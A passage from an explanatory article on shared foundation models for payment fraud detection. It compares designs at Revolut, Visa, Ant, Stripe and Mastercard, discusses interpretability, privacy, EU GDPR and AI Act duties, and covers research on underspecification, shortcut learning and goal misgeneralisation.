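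Revolut's tasks share what the backbone learned from the event histories, but each task's labels train only its own correction, so adapting the model to fraud does not change the credit score. With these corrections, the largest version beat the bank's task-specific models on all six main tasks, including fraud, although Ostroukhov and colleagues publish only relative improvements.

### Training everything at once

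Visa's *TREASURE* model trains its backbone on all its targets from the start, including the flag for abnormal behaviour, rather than handling abnormal behaviour in a separate stage. It uses about six billion transactions by 30 million cardholders, with the first 24 months for training and the next two for validation and testing.

The system groups the transactions by card and sorts them by time. Facts that stay the same for a card, such as the issuing bank, go first. The model then reads the transactions in order, using only earlier ones as context. After each transaction, one head predicts the attributes of the next one and another infers the network's signals about the current one. Those signals, which can include an approval or refusal code, exist only after the network processes the transaction, so Visa uses them only as outputs, as Caruana did with the laboratory results.

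Different attributes need different penalties. For an amount, the model predicts a mean and a spread on a logarithmic scale, and the penalty depends on how well the real amount fits. For a country, it assigns a probability to every option. There are too many merchants for that, so the model has to distinguish the right one from 1,024 others sampled at random. Using the same sample for a whole batch of cards keeps memory use manageable.

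The penalties add up to one loss, weighted so that the abnormal-behaviour flag dominates. Each training step therefore adjusts the same backbone for all the targets. This suits Visa's Stand-in Processing, in which Visa decides on a payment when the cardholder's bank is unavailable. The decision depends on whether the purchase is normal for the cardholder and how the payment network would respond, and a single model can learn both together.

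Caruana's mechanisms have more opportunity to work in Visa's design than in Revolut's, because the flag and the other targets can influence each other throughout training. This also makes them more dependent on each other, so if Visa retrained the backbone to improve merchant predictions, it would have to check the flag again. In Visa's own tests, the joint model beat two single-purpose versions, one that detected abnormal behaviour and one that predicted the next merchant, but the company was still working towards full production when it published.

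### Shared experts and separate routes

Ant's Antom model learns during training how much two tasks share. It has about 6.92 billion parameters, and any one task uses about 1.74 billion of them.

Separate encoders produce embeddings of the transaction histories and the details of the current payment, and a graph encoder does the same for the user's links to other users. PRAGMA has no equivalent of the graph encoder because it reads each history in isolation. Ostroukhov and colleagues give this as one reason for PRAGMA's poor results on money laundering.

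Ant pretrains the history encoders with the matching task described earlier, and the graph encoder with two other label-free tasks. In one, the encoder learns to produce similar embeddings for two versions of a user's network with some of the links altered. In the other, it learns to reconstruct how many relations of each kind the user has.

Labels come in at the next stage, when Ant trains the model on fraud and several auxiliary business tasks. Each task has a list of learned numbers, called a task query, that determines how much weight each piece of information receives. The fraud query might give a lot of weight to rapid retries on one device, and a routing query to the issuing bank and the currency. The result then goes to a few of the model's experts, which are sub-networks that the tasks can share. In the usual form of this design, the output for task *t* is

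Σₖ gₜₖ · Eₖ(zₜ)

where *zₜ* is the information that the query has gathered, *Eₖ* is expert *k*, and the weight *gₜₖ* is zero for most experts. Suppose fraud uses experts 1 and 2 while routing uses 2 and 3. Training on routing then affects the fraud score through expert 2 but not through expert 3. (The tasks also share the encoders, so separate experts do not isolate them completely.)

Ant also uses the model for payment routing, after further training on that task, and a single request can carry the information for both tasks. But Han and colleagues do not disclose the detailed architecture or how much the two tasks' paths through the model overlap, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tasks share most of the model's 1.74 billion parameters or mainly the encoders.

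### More tasks or more merchants

"Pooled data" can mean data for several tasks or data from several merchants, and arguments for shared models often run the two together.

| | One merchant's payments | Many merchants' payments |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud only | A shop's own fraud model | A processor's specialised fraud model |
| Fraud and other tasks | A shop's model for fraud and routing | A payment foundation model |

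Pooling data across merchants helps fraud detection because it provides a history for cards that a merchant has never seen. According to Sands, when a card is new to a merchant on Stripe, there is a 92% chance that Stripe has seen it at another merchant. However, a specialised fraud model can use the same records, and Stripe ran specialised models on its network long before it built a shared one. So the benefit of pooling tasks is only the difference between the two right-hand cells of the table.

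Experiments usually provide evidence about pooling merchants' data or pooling tasks, but not both. Han and colleagues pretrained some models on one group of merchants and adapted them to detect fraud at another, and these models did better than models trained from scratch. This supports pretraining on other merchants' histories but does not show that routing labels help to catch fraud. Visa's comparison with its single-purpose models is closer to a test of pooling tasks.

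Firms can also pool data from several countries, as Revolut does, or from several kinds of event for the same customer. The risks differ, because combining countries mixes populations with different normal spending, while combining tasks trains one model for different aims.

A model trained on data pooled across merchants can still be tailored to one of them. In 2026 Stripe described custom models that combine a merchant's own information, such as a customer's loyalty status, with data from the whole network. The company says these models detect at least 15% more fraud for early adopters, with no increase in false positives.

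### Stripe's card-testing result

In 2025 Stripe announced a foundation model trained on tens of billions of transactions. Its first public result concerned card testing, in which thieves make tiny payments with many card numbers to find out which ones work. They hide the attempts among a big retailer's ordinary sales, where 200 charges of 30 or 50 cents are easy to miss.

Sands told The Cognitive Revolution that the share of card testing Stripe detected at large merchants rose from 59% to 97%, which matches the 64% relative increase in the company's announcement. The lower figure is for Stripe's previous card-testing models, and the higher one is for a new approach based on the foundation model. The foundation model represents short sequences of payments as embeddings, where a run of nearly identical requests forms a cluster apart from normal traffic, and Stripe can block it.

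The figure comes from Stripe, which does not explain in its announcement whether the percentage counts attacks or individual payments. There is also no outside list of card-testing payments to check it against. Stripe notes that the card networks do not provide such labels, so it had to develop its own. An attack that both models missed, and that no investigator found, would not be counted in either percentage. If Stripe knew of 1,000 attacks and both models missed another 300, the true detection rate would have risen from 45% to 75%.

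The announcement also gives no figure for false positives. *Stripe’s Fraud Detection and Prevention System Is Secretly Its Best Salesman*, from the fintech research firm WhiteSight, mentions "no rise in false declines" but gives no number. This matters because genuine customers vastly outnumber attackers. Suppose a retailer receives 200,000 payments, of which 500 are card tests. Raising detection from 59% to 97% would catch 190 more of the tests. If the share of genuine payments blocked also rose from 0.05% to 0.25%, the retailer would block about 400 more genuine payments.

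Stripe also has not published an ablation, a test that removes one part of a method at a time to show which part produced the gain. At least two things changed besides the broad pretraining. The new approach uses sequences of payments, and Sands describes modelling short histories as the big advance, but a model built only to detect card testing could use the same sequences.

The labels changed too. Before using the foundation model to block payments, Stripe had it flag suspected card testing for human experts to check. Stripe then trained the old model on the labels they confirmed, and by Sands's account it improved a great deal. She does not make clear whether the 59% comes from before or after that improvement. A fairer test would give both models the same labels and histories, and train one of them from scratch on card testing alone. Without that test, the result shows that Stripe's new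 system found more card testing than its old one, but not how much of the gain came from shared training.

Results elsewhere at Stripe seem to have been less dramatic. The Stack, a technology news site, interprets Stripe's more detailed numbers as showing large gains for its biggest users, but performance about equal to or slightly below that of the previous systems for others. *TransactionGPT*, a paper from Visa, lists Stripe among the companies that have disclosed only "vague or incomplete information" about their payment models, though Visa has its own model to promote.

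### One backbone to maintain

A shared model might be cheaper to run than specialised ones, even if it caught no more fraud. Visa uses more than 100 machine-learning models, and Sands counts hundreds at Stripe. Separate models often need their own inputs, data pipelines and retraining schedules. With a common embedding, Sands says, building a new model becomes "a weekend project, not a quarter project". Stripe's teams for checking fraud, deciding on loans and applying card-network rules had also each built their own tools to gather information about merchants from the web, until one shared service replaced them.

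Training time at Revolut follows the pattern of Baxter's formula. Pretraining the largest model took about two weeks on 32 high-end graphics processors. Adapting a model to a task typically takes an eighth as long as pretraining it, which would be a little under two days for the largest model. Ostroukhov and colleagues conclude that a bank can merge "multiple independent, high-maintenance models into a single shared system" without losing accuracy.

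A shared model can also be useful sooner where labels are scarce. A firm that enters a new country may wait months for enough chargebacks to train a fraud model from scratch. In Ant's tests on two groups of merchants, a pretrained model with a quarter of the labels beat the same architecture trained from scratch on all of them. If that held in the new country, the firm could have a useful model after a few hundred frauds rather than a few thousand.

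Shared maintenance could make the fraud score more reliable as well as cheaper. Engineers can spend more time testing one backbone than each of a hundred models, and a repair to the backbone affects every task, although a fault does too. Revolut's model, for instance, uses a shared feed in which the most recent events sometimes arrive late. When the researchers removed the events most likely to be missing and rescored the payments, neither precision nor recall for fraud fell by more than 0.2%.

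Using one model for several tasks saves less computation than it might seem. If fraud and credit each have their own LoRA correction, their embeddings differ, so scoring a customer for both means running the backbone twice. Only a frozen backbone can serve every head in one run, and in Revolut's tests a frozen backbone was less accurate than LoRA.

Established fraud models are also hard to replace. Sands acknowledges that adding the raw embeddings to a model that engineers have refined for six years may not improve it. Visa's *Large transaction models (LTMs)* (2026), a sales paper for this kind of system, presents it as an addition to existing fraud defences rather than a replacement. The paper also concedes that gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and are common in banking, are quicker to deploy, easier to interpret and work well with little data. A firm that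 adopts a foundation model this way has to maintain a large new model as well as its old fraud model.

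## The case for a separate fraud model

Some people in the industry think a second model is worth its cost if it keeps the fraud score separate. They want investigators to be able to inspect the model, and they don't want a fault in routing or recommendations to affect it. They also worry that a shared embedding brings in facts about customers that shouldn't affect a fraud decision, and that a firm may not be allowed to use data it gathered to stop fraud for other tasks. A separate model doesn't solve all of these problems, since it can be as hard to interpret or as unfair as a shared one.

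### Models that people can inspect

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for inspectable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She distinguishes interpretable models, whose calculations a person can follow, from black boxes that need a separate explanation. An interpretable fraud model might give a payment two points if the device is new to the card and three if the device has tried five cards in the past hour, and stop any payment that reaches four points. If it stopped the headphones payment, an investigator could see why and notice that the count of cards was wrong. A shared backbone gives the fraud head hundreds of unnamed numbers, so even a simple linear head is hard to check.

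Rudin points out that a separate explanation can never match a black box completely, because one that did could replace the black box. An explanation can also be accurate overall but fail for the customers who need it. Suppose a simple model, offered as the explanation, agrees with the fraud model on 99.9% of a million payments. All 1,000 disagreements could fall among the 5,000 payments that the firm stopped, and the explanation would then be wrong for a fifth of those payments.

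She also argues that interpretable models often lose little accuracy on data whose columns have clear meanings. In one of her examples, a model made of three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. She reasons that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

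This argument is weaker for card histories. An engineer has to create a column such as "cards tried on this device in the past hour" from a list of 500 past payments, but a network that reads the list directly may find patterns that no engineer thought of.

### Boosted trees and pretrained networks

The usual alternative to a shared network is a set of gradient-boosted trees, which for years were the most accurate choice for tabular data. An engineer can change one of their named inputs and see how the score changes, although the trees are not interpretable in Rudin's sense because nobody can follow a thousand of them at once.

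That is no longer generally true, because of tabular foundation models. These are networks trained in advance on many tables, often synthetic ones, that can use the labelled rows of a new table to predict its missing labels without further training. In mid-2025, the benchmark *TabArena* (2025) still had the boosted-tree program LightGBM, after tuning, 118 points ahead of the foundation model TabPFN v2 on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about two contests in three. By September 2026, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the top ten were all tabular foundation models or AutoML systems, which automatically choose and combine models. That is a developer's report on its own product, but other comparisons point the same way. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found an earlier version, TabPFN-3, ahead of the boosted-tree program CatBoost on 13 of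 14 datasets for predicting loan defaults. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 across 49 datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost, another boosted-tree program. TabPFN also had the higher average in all eight tests with altered data, although in one of them the difference could have been due to chance.

Tree-based models still outperform tabular foundation models on some datasets. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared XGBoost, a tree-based model, with TabICL, a foundation model, on eight medical datasets. XGBoost did better on two large collections of intensive-care records, scoring 0.819 against 0.800 on one and 0.792 against 0.771 on the other. TabICL did better on five of the remaining six, but on two of those its lead was smaller than the variation between runs.

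None of this settles the matter for fraud. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports beating every other model on TabArena's 51 datasets, which have up to 100,000 rows each. If 0.1% of payments were fraudulent, a table of 100,000 payments would contain about 100 frauds. A model for tables also takes a payment as one row, while a transaction foundation model takes in the history that precedes it.

Ant's live result is more relevant. Han and colleagues report that the Antom model reduced the overall loss rate by 37.88% compared with XGB-Online when both could stop 0.5% of payments. If the older model let through €100,000 in losses, the new one would let through about €62,000. A firm that insisted on tree models might therefore lose much more money to fraud. However, the comparison does not show how much of the gain a tree model could recover if engineers gave it better summaries of the same histories.

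Secrecy is a weaker reason to prefer a black box. Thieves would benefit from knowing the rules, but a firm can let investigators read its model without publishing it.

### What FICO objects to

FICO, best known for American credit scores, also sells fraud models to banks, so it has a commercial interest in this debate. In *The case for purpose-built generative AI in fraud prevention*, its chief analytics officer, Scott Zoldi (2026), rejects models meant to do everything and wants independent models for different types of fraud. He also rejects transformers built for general use but endorses those trained only on transactions.

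His criticism is therefore mainly of general language models. In American Banker's *Seeking better results, FICO launches bank-specific AI models*, he objects to banks using a model they did not train without understanding what data went into it. That objection largely does not apply to a payment company that trains a backbone on its own transactions.

Zoldi's demand for independent models also counts against using a single model for every kind of fraud. It is less clear that he opposes a shared transaction backbone with a separate adaptation for each kind, since he doesn't single out such backbones and his own company, FICO, sells something similar. FICO describes its Focused Sequence Model, which detects patterns in transactions and customer behaviour, as "not limited to fraud detection" and suitable wherever a bank needs to predict the next action. When it announced its models, FICO claimed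 improvements of more than 35% in transaction analysis, including fraud detection. Zoldi's views therefore strongly support the case against using a chatbot's underlying model to score payments, but only weakly support the case against Visa's or Revolut's approach.

### When an update reaches every task

A fraud team with its own model decides when that model changes. If the team shares a backbone with others, its fraud scores can change when another team updates the backbone to improve recommendations.

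Suppose five teams each need one update a quarter, and each update has an independent 2% chance of damaging the tasks it affects. A separate fraud model gets one update a quarter, so its quarterly risk is 2%. If all five teams update a shared backbone, the fraud score is exposed to five updates and its risk rises to 9.6%. A single bad update could also damage all five tasks at once. The firm can reduce the risk by combining the five changes into one release and testing it thoroughly, but then the fraud team may have to wait for the others when a new kind of attack appears.

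Retraining the backbone can break an unchanged head, even if the new backbone is better. Suppose the fraud head gives a large weight to the twelfth number in the embedding because high values there indicate theft. After retraining, the backbone may represent theft just as well but in the fortieth number. The old head would then put that weight on the wrong number, and the firm would have to refit and recheck every head before using the new backbone. Revolut's low-rank corrections have the same weakness, because each one fits a particular version of the backbone.

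Undoing an update is also harder when tasks share a backbone. If a new backbone improves routing but catches less fraud, the firm has to give up the routing gain, accept more fraud or run two backbones.

One option is to keep the older fraud models running alongside a new one. In *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model*, Mastercard engineer Steve Flinter (2026) writes that the company plans "hybrid cybersecurity systems" that combine its current models with a new one trained on billions of transactions. Mastercard already had several specialised fraud products. TechInformed reports that Mastercard, based on its own analysis, expected one of them to raise detection rates by 20% on average.

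How much protection a hybrid gives depends on how the firm combines the models, which Flinter does not specify. The new model might develop a fault and give every payment a low score. If the firm stops any payment that either model flags, the old model still catches the fraud it caught before. If the firm averages the two scores, many frauds will score below the cutoff. If the old model uses the new one's embedding as an input, the fault spreads to the old model too.

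Blocking every payment that either model flags would also waste one of the new model's advantages. Flinter's example is a wedding ring, an expensive and very infrequent purchase that current models often wrongly flag as fraud. The new model can better recognise such a purchase as legitimate, but the customer benefits only if its approval overrides the old model's flag. The old model then no longer protects the firm when the new one wrongly approves a payment.

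The arrangement may also be temporary. Flinter hopes the new model will greatly reduce the number of models Mastercard maintains for different markets, uses and customers, which is now in the thousands. Retiring older models would leave Mastercard with fewer to fall back on. *Mastercard keeps tabs on fraud with new foundation model* (Shaon, 2026) links the hybrid strategy to the danger that a fault in a widely used model could affect the whole system. That is the reporter's interpretation; Flinter presents the hybrid as a way to strengthen defences.

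JPMorganChase has moved further towards sharing. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* (2026) reports that the bank built one model to detect fraud, predict whether a payment will be authorised and decide when to retry it. The reported improvement was up to 85.5% for card fraud and 27.4% for fraud on ACH, the American network for transfers between banks. Such gains could justify some extra risk of a failure that affects all three tasks at once, but an average improvement doesn't show how bad that failure would be.

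### What Revolut's fraud model learns from profiles

A shared backbone also tends to keep information about who the customer is, and the fraud head may rely on it. For example, researchers recovered customers' ages from card-history embeddings.

Ostroukhov and colleagues measured how much customer profiles contributed to the smallest version of Revolut's PRAGMA model by comparing it with a version given only events. Besides milestone dates, the profile includes the customer's balance band, subscription plan, insurance status and service region. Adding the profile raised fraud precision by 46.8% and recall by 85.6%.

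These are relative increases. If the events-only model had caught 35% of the fraud with 20% precision, the full model would have caught 65% with 29% precision. Both figures rose, so the researchers had not simply set the model to stop more payments. The fraud predictions evidently rely a good deal on the profile, at least in this version.

That is not evidence of discrimination. The researchers removed the whole profile at once, so the result does not show which fields mattered. Much of the gain may have come from the age of the account, because a large transfer from an account opened yesterday is suspicious whoever owns it. The profile fields that Ostroukhov and colleagues name do not include the customer's age or gender. A test for discrimination would compare how often the model stops honest customers in different groups, then ask whether any difference is justified. The experiment did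 neither. A more precise model could even stop fewer honest customers in every group.

### When a harmless field acts as a proxy

A proxy is a field that stands in for another one, as a region can stand in for ethnicity. Suppose a model stops 5% of honest payments in one region, where fraud is common, and 0.4% elsewhere. Half of group A lives in that region, but only a tenth of group B. If both groups make equally many payments per person:

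| | Share living in the region | Honest payments stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 2.7% |
| Group B | 10% | 0.86% |

Honest members of group A have their payments stopped about three times as often, although the model has no field for the group. Deleting the region may not help, because the shops in a card's history also reveal where its owner lives. Under EU equality law, a neutral rule that puts an ethnic group or one sex at a particular disadvantage can still be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Stopping fraud is plainly a legitimate aim, but it is harder to say whether the firm could catch about as much fraud with a smaller gap between the groups.

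*Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Bank Account Fraud datasets, which researchers can use to study such gaps. The datasets contain synthetic bank account applications generated from a real bank's anonymised records, and they come in versions with different built-in biases. In one, for example, fraud is more common in one group than in another. A false alarm here can lead a bank to refuse an honest person an account.

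In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) examined a real account-opening system and found that unfairness depended on how the algorithm interacted with biases in the data. An algorithm that looked fair under one kind of bias could look worse under another. Adjusting the data before training equalised the groups' error rates in some settings but failed in more complicated ones. Both studies concern account applications, so their error rates may not carry over to card payments.

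A separate fraud model is not necessarily fair, because it can also use region and account age. A shared backbone adds the danger of keeping attributes that other tasks need, which the fraud team may not know are there. The firm can try to remove them with a training penalty like the one Sakhno and colleagues used, or check the error rates for each group. That check requires knowing which customers belong to which group, so deleting every record of age or sex makes a proxy harder to detect.

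### What an embedding can give away

A shared backbone gives other teams hundreds of numbers about a customer, from which they could extract further facts, whereas a fraud model with a single output gives only one number about a payment. Flinter says Mastercard is developing tools to give teams across the company access to its model.

In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) recovered 92% of short texts exactly from their embeddings. Those texts were 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, whereas a Revolut history can contain 6,500 events, far too many to reconstruct in full from an embedding of about a thousand numbers. But an intruder may not need the full history. Spending categories alone could suggest that someone is ill or gambles, and Sakhno and colleagues largely recovered these categories from CoLES embeddings.

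Removing names before training gives limited protection. In *Unique in the Shopping Mall*, de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015) studied three months of card records for 1.1 million people and found that the place and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them. Mastercard says it removes all personal data from the transactions it uses for training. Ostroukhov and colleagues call Revolut's histories "pseudonymised" in one passage and "fully anonymised" in another. Under EU law, anonymous data fall outside data protection rules, whereas pseudonymised data remain personal data for a firm that can link them back to the customer.

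A firm can limit the exposure by giving each team only the output of the model head for its own task, but it then loses some of the convenience of a shared embedding.

### Data collected to stop fraud

Under the principle of purpose limitation in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a firm must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Suppose the shop's payment company records details of the buyer's phone to check whether a thief is using her card. Using those details to recommend speakers to her, or to set the interest rate on her loan, would serve a different purpose.

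A firm may be allowed to use data for a different purpose. Unless the customer consents or a law permits the new use, the firm has to weigh how closely the purposes are connected, what she could reasonably expect, how sensitive the data are, how the new use might affect her and how well the firm protects her. Using the phone data to improve another fraud check would probably be acceptable. Using them to set her interest rate would be much harder to defend, because data she supplied for her own protection could make her loan more expensive.

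The GDPR recognises processing that is strictly necessary to prevent fraud as a legitimate interest of the firm, but it lets a customer object to direct marketing at any time, and the firm must then stop. With separate models, the firm can remove her from the marketing system and keep checking her payments for fraud. If the two tasks share a backbone, the firm can stop sending her embedding to the recommendation head, but her past payments have already influenced the parameters that the head uses for everyone else.

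The GDPR has no specific rule on backbones, so whether that influence counts as continued marketing use is a matter of interpretation. Under a lenient reading, only what the firm does with her embedding now would matter. A strict reading would also require a valid purpose for training the shared parameters, covering every task they serve. In its Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that authorities must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, so a firm can't assume that the parameters contain none of the customer's personal data.

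### The AI Act's line between fraud and credit

The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on what a system is for. Point 5(b) of its Annex III classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". Scores for lending to companies fall outside this point. Providers of high-risk systems have to examine their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible, among other duties.

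These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law that entered into force on July 27 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For the uses in Annex III, they will now apply from December 2, 2027.

The Act has no special rule for one backbone that serves both fraud and credit, so what follows is again interpretation. The credit system consists of the backbone and the credit head, and a duty to examine its training data would mean little if it excluded the data used to train the backbone. The firm should therefore expect the high-risk duties to apply to the backbone too. The fraud system would still fall under the exception because its purpose has not changed, but the credit system would not qualify just because it shares parameters with the fraud system.

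The boundary between fraud detection and credit scoring is less clear for borrowers who never intend to repay. A lender could call predicting this "fraud detection", although it closely resembles predicting default. If the lender used the score to set interest rates, it would be assessing creditworthiness under another name. A firm that repurposes an existing fraud system for credit scoring also becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25.

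Supporters of shared training can reply that a firm could separate the data without separating the whole model. It could train the backbone only on data that every task is allowed to use, and keep the phone details and confirmed frauds for the fraud head or its correction. Revolut's design suits this approach because fraud labels enter only after pretraining, and Ostroukhov and colleagues acknowledge that regulation limits which features a bank can use for certain decisions. The separation would be harder with Visa's design, where the flag for abnormal behaviour helps to train the shared backbone from the start. But the other tasks would then learn nothing from the fraud data, and the fraud head would have to learn from its most informative data on its own.

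## The case that test scores do not show what a model has learned

A firm chooses its fraud model, separate or shared, by test scores. People who hold the third view object that many different models usually reach the same low penalty on past payments. These models can disagree about kinds of payment missing from the data, and neither the training nor the test determines which one the firm gets.

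### Two rules with the same score

Suppose a firm has a million past payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent. In every fraud, the device was new to the card and the merchant was foreign. Another 4,000 payments had both features because honest customers had bought a phone before a trip. The remaining 995,000 had neither.

One model stops every payment from a new device, and another stops every payment to a foreign merchant. Both stop the same 5,000 payments, which include all 1,000 frauds, so both have 100% recall and 20% precision. They also tie on any payments the firm holds back for testing. Ten times as many payments from the same months would not separate them either, as long as the two features kept coinciding.

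The next month, a thief uses a stolen card on a new phone at a domestic shop. The first model stops the payment and the second approves it. If many thieves do the same while other customers go on holiday, the results might be:

| Payments next month | Number | New-device model | Foreign-merchant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, new device, foreign merchant | 400 | Stops | Stops |
| Fraud, new device, domestic merchant | 600 | Stops | Approves |
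| Honest, known device, foreign merchant | 10,000 | Approves | Stops |

Recall is now 100% for the first model and 40% for the second, which also blocks 10,000 holidaymakers.

Chance can decide which model the firm gets. Suppose the score is

s = w_D · D + w_F · F + b

where D is 1 for a new device and F is 1 for a foreign merchant. In the training data D always equals F, so the penalty depends only on the sum of the two weights. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays as it was at the random start. If the best sum is 6 and the weights start at 2 and 0, they end at 4 and 2. If they start at 0 and 2, they end at 2 and 4. The new phone at the domestic shop then adds 4 to the score in one model and 2 in the other, which may put the payment on different sides of the cutoff.

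Real features rarely coincide so perfectly. A few payments where they differ push training towards one rule, but the push may be very weak. If the rules disagree on ten payments in a million, and the wrong rule adds 5 to the penalty on each, the average penalty rises by only 0.00005.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested how much such arbitrary choices matter. They call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photographs, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of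 about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

Starting from the same pretrained model did not remove the problem. The researchers adapted one pretrained model to the same photographs 30 times, varying only the random choices made each time. The 30 resulting models averaged 86.2% on the ordinary test, again with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, but the standard deviation rose to 1.9 points on low-contrast images.

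A medical example from the same study is closer to the case of a firm entering a new market. Ten models that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina started from the same backbone and differed only in the random start of their adaptation. Their results varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new-camera set had only 287 photographs, but D'Amour and colleagues estimated that chance would rarely produce such a large difference in variation. Two of the models gave probabilities that were similarly reliable for each familiar camera but differed clearly in reliability for the new one. A firm that sets its cutoff by probability could face the same problem in a new country.

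The seed can also affect how much a model relies on gender. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models matched human ratings about equally well. The researchers then measured how closely each model's links between occupations and gender correlated with American employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and part of the variation came from the pretraining run. This suggests that the seed of a payment company's shared backbone could affect every head built on it, including how much each head relies on a proxy for sex.

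Using a simple, separate model for a task does not prevent underspecification. The researchers built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly duplicate one another, so each model used a different selection from the groups of near-duplicates. The models performed almost equally well on British patients but varied far more on other patients, and the correlation between a model's performance on the two groups was only 0.135. Fraud models also have near-duplicate inputs, such as the number of cards tried on a device in the past hour and in the past day.

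Test scores are still quite informative. The adapted models averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, against 19.7% for those trained from scratch, a gap far larger than any variation between seeds. Supporters of shared training can fairly say that a model with a much higher test score will probably do better elsewhere too. The experiment is evidence against using scores alone to choose between models with nearly equal scores. Full-strength pixelation is also a harsh test. On unaltered photographs of objects in varied settings, the variation between seeds was only two to five times as large as on comparable standard photographs.

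### Shortcuts and the moved coin

In other cases every seed gives the same wrong result. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces many failures of neural networks to shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label for an unintended reason and fail when conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions. Using the ink improved the test score because it reflected a doctor's judgement, which may have drawn on facts outside the photograph. But the network was supposed to help make that judgement, before there was any ink.

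The equivalent in payments would be a field that investigators fill in only after they suspect fraud. A model that used the field would score very well on past payments but would not have that information for new ones. Retraining with another seed would not help, because the best-scoring model has to use the field. The firm would have to remove the field or record its value at the time of payment.

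Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related fault in systems that choose actions. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the network still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end. They call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its skill in new conditions but acts as if it were rewarded for something else.

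An average score can hide a model's failure to learn the intended task. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a baseline agent got the moved coin 55.50% of the time and the trained agent only 3.63 percentage points more often, an advantage that may come entirely from avoiding hazards. Without the baseline, the trained agent's 59% might look like partial success.

Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments closely resembles the two fraud rules. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. Training had never separated colour from shape. The agent went to the yellow gem 89% of the time. The researchers report that the failures in their experiments were consistent across random seeds, so chance did not decide between the two features. They suggest that training favours whatever is easier to learn. "Foreign merchant" is a single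 field, while "unusual for this card" requires comparing a payment with the card's whole history. A fraud model may therefore tend towards the foreign merchant rule, even if the other would remain useful for longer.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the fault. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. These results support pooling payments across merchants and countries, since the pool is more likely to include payments that have only one of two features that usually occur together. Pooling helps only if some of those payments are labelled frauds, and a new kind of fraud usually makes up far less than 2% of payment data.

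### Security classifiers that learned the dataset

Classifiers that detect malicious software or network attacks are more like fraud models than image classifiers are, because the bad cases are rare and come from opponents. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common flaws and found at least three in every paper. The data were at least partly unrepresentative in 90% of the papers. In 73%, the model or its designers had at least partly used information that would not be available in practice, such as data from the future. There was clear evidence of shortcuts in 20%, but many papers did not examine what their models had learned.

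The reviewers then showed how one such flaw can produce a shortcut. Researchers who collect Android apps easily end up with harmless ones from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. Arp and colleagues trained two known types of detector on such a dataset, with 10,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious apps. They then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play and retrained the detectors. For one of them, DREBIN, recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, so it missed about four times as much malware. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. In the mixed dataset, the web address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to recognise which store an app came from. Malware that gets into Google Play could also be harder to detect, which may explain some of the fall.

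In another test, the researchers examined programs that identify a programmer from source code. Contestants in a programming competition had pasted personal templates into their files, often without using them. When the researchers removed the unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48%. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained the programs, accuracy was only 6–7% below the original. The programs had relied heavily on the templates although other evidence in the files was almost as good. A fraud model could likewise rely on a feature it could do almost as well without, and a high test score would give its engineers no reason to check.

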